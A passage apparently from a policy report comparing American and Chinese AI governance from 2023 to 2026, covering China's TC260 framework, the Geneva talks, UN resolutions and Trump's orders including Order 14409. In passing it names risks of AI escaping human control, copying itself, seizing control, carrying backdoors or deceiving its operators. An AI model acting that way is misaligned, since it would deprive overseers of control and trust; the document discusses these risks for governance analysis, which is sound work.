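Meanwhile, concern about more extreme dangers was growing, mostly among scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, spoke about AI safety more often and more urgently in 2023. In October he and his co-authors warned in a paper that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. One co-author was Lan Xue, who chaired the ministry committee behind the 2021 norm on human control. Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence on Chinese policy than company executives do, which would help explain how the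 concern reached officials.

Party leaders had begun to discuss AI risk. In May 2023, Xi presided over a national security meeting at which political security was also a priority. A state newspaper then reported a call to assess AI's potential risks and ensure "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI", as quoted in the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). By October, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included human control of AI among its principles.

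The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its resolution on economic and social reform on July 18, 2024, and published it three days later, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counts only four mentions of AI in the document, which lists 300 reform measures to be achieved by 2029. Three concern promoting AI as an industry, international cooperation, and the management of generative AI, the last in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion. The fourth calls for oversight of AI safety.

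That call appears in the same sentence as a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so a reader could think it is about hacking. Sheehan reads it as being about large-scale dangers to the public, which seems the better interpretation. The Party's own explanations didn't settle the question. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, was much closer to the concerns of Western AI safety researchers and called for research into "frontier safety technology". The leadership had clearly decided that China should have a system of AI safety oversight, but it had not said which risks the system was meant to address.

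### TC260's first framework

Seven weeks after the resolution, TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) presents the framework in the context of the oversight system that the Party had just called for. The timing fits that account, but in the text TC260 names only Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the policy it was carrying out.

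SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has four main principles:

- **Be inclusive and prudent.** The state encourages innovation and acts promptly when AI threatens national security, the public interest or individual rights.
- **Govern with agility.** Officials keep track of changing risks and adjust their measures.
- **Combine technology and management.** Researchers, providers and users each have their own responsibilities, under the eye of government, industry bodies and the public.
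- **Cooperate openly.** Countries share good practice and build a consensus on global governance.

These principles are broad enough that few governments would object to them. The preamble is more distinctively Chinese. It aims to prioritize AI's "innovative development" and safeguard national sovereignty.

TC260 lists 26 risks, 13 inherent in the technology and 13 arising from its use. The inherent risks are faults in algorithms, data and the systems that run them, such as opaque reasoning, bias, false answers, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. TC260 groups the risks of use by the area they affect: cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics. It separates inherent risks from risks of use because developers can reduce the former by building the system better, whereas the latter also call for limits on who may use the system and for what.

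Two of TC260's placements are odd. It lists a cutoff of foreign chips as an inherent risk, although the cutoff would result from another government's export policy. This choice probably reflects anger at American export controls. It also lists AI seizing control from humans among the ethical risks of use, although such behavior would presumably come from the model itself. This suggests that in 2024 the drafters weren't sure where loss of control belonged.

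China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, gives little guidance on what to do about AI that escapes human control. Its table of risks and technical remedies pairs this risk with emergency management for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other important sectors. That might help a power company whose AI had gone wrong, but it would do little about a model copying itself elsewhere. The clearest instruction to keep AI under human control is addressed to users in those same sectors, and the guidelines for developers have no equivalent.

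### The dangers compared

The Interim Measures fit well with the common summary that American texts focus on weapons, cyberattack, civil rights and AI that evades control, and Chinese texts on social stability, content and national security. That summary is much less accurate for the documents of 2024, including NIST's July guide to generative AI.

| Danger | Order 14110, principles and reporting duty | NIST's 2024 guide | Interim Measures | TC260 framework |
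|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes, a principle of its own | Yes | Yes, with nine grounds listed | Yes |
| Threats to political or social order | Only as disinformation | Only as disinformation | Yes, at the head of the content rules | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | Yes, in the definition of a dual-use model | No | No | Yes, last of 26 |
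| Cutoff of foreign chips | No | No | No | Yes |

The US and Chinese texts describe weapons risks in nearly the same words. Biden's order refers to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" and then uses four verbs for what such people might do with weapons of mass destruction: design, synthesize, acquire and use. TC260's text refers to "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts", followed by the same four verbs in the same order. Both then list automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and attacks on a "wide range of potential targets". TC260 almost certainly drew on the American definition. It added missiles, dropped radiological weapons, and moved the danger of AI evading human control out of this passage to the end of its list.

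In 2024, the usual contrast between US and Chinese policy on loss of control was briefly reversed. NIST's guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks, but a system escaping human control is not among them. NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative" ones from future systems. Two months later, China's TC260 included loss of control and went further than Biden's order by raising the possibility that AI might "become self-aware". Biden's order mentions evasion of human control in a definition but not in its eight principles.

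NIST lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so weapons come first because their entry begins with "CBRN", the abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. TC260's list is not alphabetical, so the last place given to loss of control may be significant. It may also just reflect the heading, which is about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future".

Texts from both countries address discrimination and harmful content. China's Interim Measures require providers to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age, health and other grounds. On paper, this duty is more direct than the principle in Biden's order, which is addressed to federal agencies. Several of the twelve risks NIST listed concern content: false statements, violent or hateful material, disinformation and abusive images. NIST did not treat criticism of the government as a risk, whereas the Interim Measures make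 content illegal if it harms "the nation's image". TC260's framework is milder in tone. It mentions "ideological security" once and never mentions the Core Socialist Values, perhaps because the committee also issued it in English and hoped for foreign readers.

### Launching a chatbot in October 2024

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each had a new chatbot ready in October 2024, and each model had taken 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold.

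The American company could launch its model the same day. It didn't have to report to the Commerce Department, and NIST's guidance was optional. The July 2023 pledges applied only if the company had joined them, and even then might not have covered the model, depending on how it compared with the frontier. Federal laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection did apply, as Biden noted in his order, but a regulator or an injured customer would normally invoke them only after something had gone wrong.

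The Chinese company's legal duties began much earlier, with its training data, which had to come from lawful sources. The company also needed consent or another legal basis for using any personal information in the data. Before opening the chatbot to the public, it had to complete the security assessment and file its algorithm. After the launch, it had to label generated images and video, guard against addiction among children, run a complaints system, deal with illegal answers and report them, and open its records to inspectors. TC260's framework, then a month old, added recommendations on testing but no legal duties.

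If both models had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train and both companies used them only in-house, the Chinese company would have no obligations under the Interim Measures, because it would not be serving the public. TC260 had recommended registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no number.

The government would now be interested in the American company even if it had no product. The company had to answer the January survey if it received it. Otherwise, its obligations were less certain, because Biden's order instructed the commerce secretary to require reports, but the permanent rule for collecting them was still a draft, open for public comment until October 11. Under that draft, the company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter, including about models it planned to start developing in the next six months, and answer follow-up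 questions within 30 days. It could still have released the model while the bureau was reading its answers.

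## Declarations, UN resolutions and first bilateral talks, 2023 and 2024

While domestic regulators were deciding what obligations chatbot companies had to their governments, US and Chinese diplomats began applying the same principles in their dealings with other countries. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the United States and China joined one declaration, co-sponsored each other's resolutions at the United Nations, and met once for formal talks on AI risk.

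### A button at the Security Council

On July 18, 2023, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles: put ethics first, keep AI safe and controllable, give developing countries equal access, keep research and exchange open, and use the technology peacefully. Under the second principle, he wanted humanity to be able to halt AI at critical moments. Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the English versions differ slightly. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), refers to a "pause button". The Chinese mission's English text, which AGORA reproduces as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), uses the more final-sounding "stop button".

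Zhang clearly used "controllable" to mean that people can control the AI itself, since he also compared AI to a runaway horse. He did not say who would press the button. The Interim Measures, which Beijing issued the same month, did not require Chinese developers to build such a button.

Under his third principle, Zhang complained about rich countries that build "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct other countries' technology. The translations differ again here, with "certain developed countries" in the UN record and "a certain developed country" in the mission's text. Delegates would almost certainly have taken the singular to mean the United States.

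The American diplomat Jeffrey DeLaurentis spoke next. He cited NIST's risk framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both nonbinding, as evidence of American principles. He mentioned human control only for military AI, which he said must be accountable to a human chain of command. He also said that no country should use AI to censor or repress people. He didn't name China, but his remark and Zhang's complaint about clubs were early versions of the grievances that the two governments raised in Geneva ten months later.

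### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure program (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's UN mission sent the text to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The choice of the forum and the UN suggests that Beijing was mainly trying to reach developing countries.

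The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, has an introduction and eleven suggestions. The introduction calls for AI that is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The first three words are close to the formula Chinese leaders use at home, while "equitable" is meant for foreign readers.

Under the suggestion on equality, all countries would have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of "social system" counters the argument that a one-party state such as China should have less access to the technology than a democracy. The suggestion also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. The US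 Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before Xi's speech. Taken literally, an equal right to develop AI would rule out withholding chips from anyone on security grounds, even a hostile army. The ministry did not discuss that case, but it asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

The Initiative's fifth suggestion covers human control and testing based on levels of risk. It calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. This wording came from the 2021 norms, where the principle was mostly about an individual's freedom to refuse or leave an AI service. The Initiative applies it to how developers build the system, but the ministry still didn't specify whether the human in control should be the developer, the user or an official.

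The ministry also wanted AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. This is hard to reconcile with human control, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem, because users can modify them without the developer knowing. The Initiative offers no solution, and the American government had not found one either.

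The last suggestion supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July, Zhang had asked only for guiding principles and a coordinating role for the UN. Developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly, so a UN institution would probably suit China better than one the United States designed with its allies. China later launched its own organization, WAICO.

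Another suggestion is that companies selling AI abroad should strictly obey local law. An American chatbot company in China would therefore have to follow the content rules in the Interim Measures. The Initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's "social system" or "social order". It says a great deal about the rights of states but does not use the phrase "human rights".

### What Bletchley committed them to

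Two weeks later, China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mentions human rights twice and is far more specific about the dangers of AI than anything the US and Chinese governments had previously accepted together. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognized problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend.

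The two governments committed to much less than this diagnosis might suggest. They resolved to continue cooperating, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and to support an international network of safety research. Each would write its own risk-based policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times, including in the main promise, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

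The Bletchley Declaration says that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But it doesn't require any specific test, set a level of capability above which testing must happen, or name a body to hear complaints. If a laboratory in either country had released a powerful model without testing it in December 2023, the laboratory would have ignored the declaration, but its government would not have broken any promise. The declaration also leaves out export controls, which suited the US government.

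The summit's second day produced a more practical document, without China. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union recognized that governments had a growing role in making sure outside evaluators tested frontier models before and after release. The governments planned to develop shared testing methods and, when it was safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. Ten companies took part, none of them Chinese. The participants wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests", which gives some support to Zhang's complaint about clubs. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also began without China, as MacCarthy and Schonander note with regret.

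### Two accounts of Woodside

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Only the US account, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), ties the planned talks on AI to the risks of AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions AI four times, always in connection with cooperation or dialogue, and lists it with trade, agriculture and climate change.

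The ministry reported that Xi told Biden export controls, investment screening and sanctions were depriving the Chinese people of their "right to development". The White House reported that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security. Both governments kept the dispute over chips, which AI runs on, separate from their sentence on AI.

The Chinese readout is better evidence of what Beijing was willing to put in writing than of what its leaders thought, so it does not show that they saw no danger. That evening Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the presidents had discussed AI along with Ukraine, climate change and "other global challenges", according to *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Strategic Significance and Far-reaching Impact* (2023). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that in private Xi and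 Wang had seemed convinced that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

The missing words would have settled the subject of the talks. American officials had a presidential instruction to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while Chinese officials had an instruction to hold talks on AI, which could include almost anything. Brookings warned at the time that "AI" had no specific meaning in many US–China exchanges and might cover self-driving cars, facial recognition, ChatGPT or a robot apocalypse. It also predicted that a Chinese attempt to negotiate over chips or an American attempt to condemn Chinese surveillance would lead nowhere.

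### Geneva, May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange. Wang and Sullivan agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold them that spring, according to *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (Sun and Liu, 2024). Sun and Liu, who work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the delegations start by exchanging views on terminology and policy. In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken discussed the talks with Wang in Beijing (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

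Before leaving for the talks, American officials told reporters that the meeting would produce no particular agreement or joint research, and that US policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). This ruled out the topic that China most wanted to discuss.

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14. The leaders of the American side were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the Party's foreign affairs office.

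Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

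These accounts are mostly American, and the official lists show that the Chinese delegation did include agencies that knew the subject. The Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry had written much of China's AI policy. The difference was probably in who led the delegation and what it had come to achieve. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, notes that Yang, a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, was in charge instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. Yang was a sensible choice if, as the newsletter argues, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated talks on climate.

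The United States and China did not issue a joint statement on their talks. The American account is *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its own account on social media, and Geopolitechs translated it.

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
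| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | People-centered, beneficial, safe and fair |
| World governance | More consensus on the basis of those three qualities | A leading role for the UN, and widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed |

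The fourth row contains both of the dead ends that Brookings had predicted. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson gave no details of the misuse. Geopolitechs assumes that the complaint was about surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

Neither statement mentions human control, although Zhang had asked for a stop button ten months earlier and Biden's executive order had listed evasion of human control as one sign of a dangerous model. The delegates may still have discussed the subject. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. Sullivan had an interest in the talks looking worthwhile, and neither official statement lists any such areas.

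### Why no second round followed

Sullivan and Wang met again in Beijing in August 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. This time the Chinese government published the more definite promise, though without a date. Biden left office in January 2025 before any second round was held.

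Neither government gave an official reason. Sullivan blames the change of president for what came afterwards. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue. He said they had a more laissez-faire view of AI and didn't seem interested. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue (RSIS, 2024).

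This explanation is plausible for 2025, but the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to hold another round. The more likely obstacle in 2024 was that a second meeting would have gone the same way as the first. Washington still would not negotiate over chips, and Beijing had little reason to send engineers to discuss a danger its delegates considered theoretical. Sullivan also says Chinese officials tend to suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on a technology. The approaching American election was probably another obstacle, since any concession China made might have gone to an administration that would leave office in January.

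### The two General Assembly resolutions

The two governments were more successful at the UN that year. On March 21, 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. On July 1, it adopted a Chinese-led one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote, with more than 120 countries co-sponsoring the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one. The two presidents cited their "co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions" when they met in Lima that November, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi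 Jinping* (2024).

The American resolution is mainly about what AI should be like. It encourages governments to develop safeguards, supports testing before and after release, and asks countries not to use systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. It also has a good deal on helping poorer countries catch up, which is the main focus of the Chinese resolution. The Chinese resolution calls for training, knowledge sharing and cooperation between richer and poorer countries, with a central role for the UN. It has much less on how to test whether a system is safe.

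China could co-sponsor the American text without giving up much. The title links safety to "sustainable development", which suited Beijing's view that governance should also help countries develop. The human rights language was no harder to accept than the language China had endorsed at UNESCO in 2021 and at Bletchley, and nobody would inspect Chinese surveillance systems for compliance. Opposing the resolution would also have looked odd to the developing countries that Xi was trying to win over with his Initiative.

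The United States' own resolution already included capacity-building. The Chinese drafters had left out the Initiative's attack on "unilateral coercive measures" and its call for a new international institution, and called instead for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Both sides could accept that phrase without giving way, because a Chinese diplomat could read it as criticism of chip controls, while an American could read it as ordinary trade language or even as criticism of China's treatment of foreign companies.

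Both resolutions also cover only civilian AI, so they did not affect either country's military. A small country could cite either text when asking the United States or China for training or computing power. But it could not use the Chinese resolution to require the United States to license a chip sale, or the US resolution to obtain test results from a Chinese laboratory.

### If the texts bind no one

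A skeptic could argue that governments sign such texts because signing commits them to nothing. Much of the record supports this. Sheehan noted that Beijing joined the Bletchley Declaration partly because it imposed no new requirements. The practical plan for testing models came a day later and did not include China. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The United States kept its chip controls after co-sponsoring a resolution on sharing the benefits of AI, and China kept its content rules after co-sponsoring one on human rights.

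Even the Lima statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, the most specific promise of the period, fits this explanation fairly well. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already considered the policy wise for its own reasons, so the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it.

Officials on both sides were careful with their wording because they expected others to quote it back to them. China's foreign ministry published a long account of the Woodside meeting that never connected AI to risk. The White House left the second round of talks out of its August readout. Sullivan recalls that the single sentence agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to reveal a disagreement with Russia.

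Each government has already endorsed some wording that the other used first. In Lima, the presidents agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's Initiative had applied the same adjectives to military AI a year earlier, and they now appeared in a White House document. The White House had used "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for the company pledges of July 2023 and for Biden's executive order that October. Less than five months after the order, the same words appeared in the title of a UN resolution, which China co-sponsored. At Geneva, the American delegation called for further consensus "on that basis". The resolution remained in place after Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

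Later negotiators can thus reuse a shared vocabulary even after the government that introduced it has left office, which saves them some work. An American diplomat raising loss of control can point out that China acknowledged the problem in writing at Bletchley, and a Chinese diplomat can cite a resolution that the United States co-sponsored when discussing access for developing countries.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, collects Chinese statements from Zhang's remark about a button to a 2026 speech in which Xi again called for AI to be "always under human control". MIRI considers them evidence of a desire to coordinate, but it is easy to make too much of them. They show that China has used the phrase consistently. China was also consistent about export controls, which its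 delegates spent their time on at Geneva.

The two governments also did not agree on what the terms they both used meant. Sun and Liu's advice to begin with terminology was sound, but neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions any discussion of definitions.

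## American principles under the second Trump administration

### Dominance as the stated aim

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's Order 14110, President Trump signed Order 14179. He wrote in the new order that developers must build systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance American "dominance" in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). This policy sentence does not mention safety, the first of Biden's eight principles, although a broad reading of "national security" would cover some of the same dangers.

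In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It would still test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and companies would still take part by agreement. It also gained the job of examining foreign models for hidden flaws and hostile influence.

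The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it is about removing regulation, building data centers and selling American AI to allies. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. But it also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it recommended research into interpretability and control, on the grounds that developers can't fully explain their models' behavior. The same concern would have fit in Biden's order, but it takes up only a few paragraphs of this plan, which is mainly about winning the AI race.

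On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an order that sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma.

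Trump's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Most engineers would accept the first principle. The second is harder to apply because an agency has to decide which judgments are partisan, though the order itself already classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. China's Interim Measures also regulate what models may say about politics, but they cover every chatbot offered to the public, while Trump's order covers only models supplied to the government. The order may still affect other customers, since few developers will want to train a second model for federal use.

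### The fight over state laws

Trump next moved against state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

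This dispute matters for safety because, as Pillsbury notes, states such as New York and California had been passing laws on frontier models, and there was no federal equivalent. If the administration defeated the state laws before Congress passed its own, developers of the most capable models would have almost no binding duties specific to AI.

In March 2026, the White House gave Congress its own recommendations in a National Policy Framework for AI. One was to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about national security in consultation with industry, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording is not urgent, but a month later the administration was worried about a specific model.

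### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software.

In his first public reaction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proudly called Mythos a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China, the Miami Herald reported, though he estimated the lead at only three to six months. Other officials were more nervous, and the White House objected when Anthropic planned to give the preview to another 70 organizations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. It wasn't clear what legal authority the White House had to stop the expansion.

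The administration then started looking for a policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with industry in late April, and officials considered having the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In early May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

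The change was greater in tone than in practice. According to MeriTalk, CAISI said at the time that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agency had been doing the work the Action Plan assigned it while the president's public statements were almost entirely about speed, and senior officials took an interest in the results after Mythos.

In June the government went much further and put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, this "effectively took" the models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before letting them return. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but these probably cut off American customers too because a company that sells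 access over the internet cannot easily separate them from foreign ones.

The episode showed that the government could keep a frontier model from the public without any law about AI, a power that Biden's reporting requirement had never given it. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had tried to label its models a security risk, so other companies could not be sure how much the controls were due to the models' abilities and how much to Anthropic's bad relations with Washington.

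### Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in May. The draft would have asked developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products. The administration was also divided, according to the law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico. Trump postponed the signing ceremony hours beforehand, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On May 21 he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), from the newsletter binarybreakaway.

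Trump signed a revised version, Order 14409, without a ceremony on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted attack. Section 3 covers the models themselves.

Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, uses them to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let partners such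 as operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

Each step is optional for the company. Trump also added a clause, section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or clearance to develop or release a model.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does, though many summaries describe it as a period before public release. If officials had the model for the full 30 days and partners then had exclusive access for two months, officials would have first seen it about 90 days before its public release, much as the May draft envisaged. But the order says "up to 30 days" and sets no minimum, so a developer could give its model to officials on a Monday and to partners on the Tuesday and still comply.

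Order 14409 covers less than Biden's order in some respects and more in others.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model into scope | Computing power used in training, above a published number | Hacking ability, above a classified threshold |
| Dangers in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| What the developer does | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give officials access to the model |
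| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA, for deciding which models qualify |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The narrower definition leaves a serious gap. The order would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or one that tended to deceive its operators, unless the model was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into a system, to AI security, meaning protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

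NSA testers can learn more from using a model than Commerce officials could learn from a company's account of its own tests. A threshold based on a model's abilities is also a better measure of danger than one based on computing power. But a company can't calculate in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold, so it has to ask.

Section 3(c) is also narrow, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and export controls rest on such a law. The government could therefore tell every developer that review is voluntary and still do to another company what it did to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case might affect companies' compliance with the order. Companies will most likely volunteer because they have seen what may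 happen if they do not.

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires AI systems adopted by the military and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This is the clearest principle of human control in any of Trump's second-term texts on AI, but it covers only the systems those agencies use.

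### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the administration had met its August 1 deadline for designing the voluntary framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish it, so nobody outside the process could check whether it did. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. The official said the White House had no plan to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was not secret.

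The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the text in Washington. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they discussed open-source models, though its sources would not elaborate. It remained unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

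Officials told CAISI, the one testing body that had been publishing results, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The order favors the NSA. It includes the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, through NIST, and doesn't mention CAISI.

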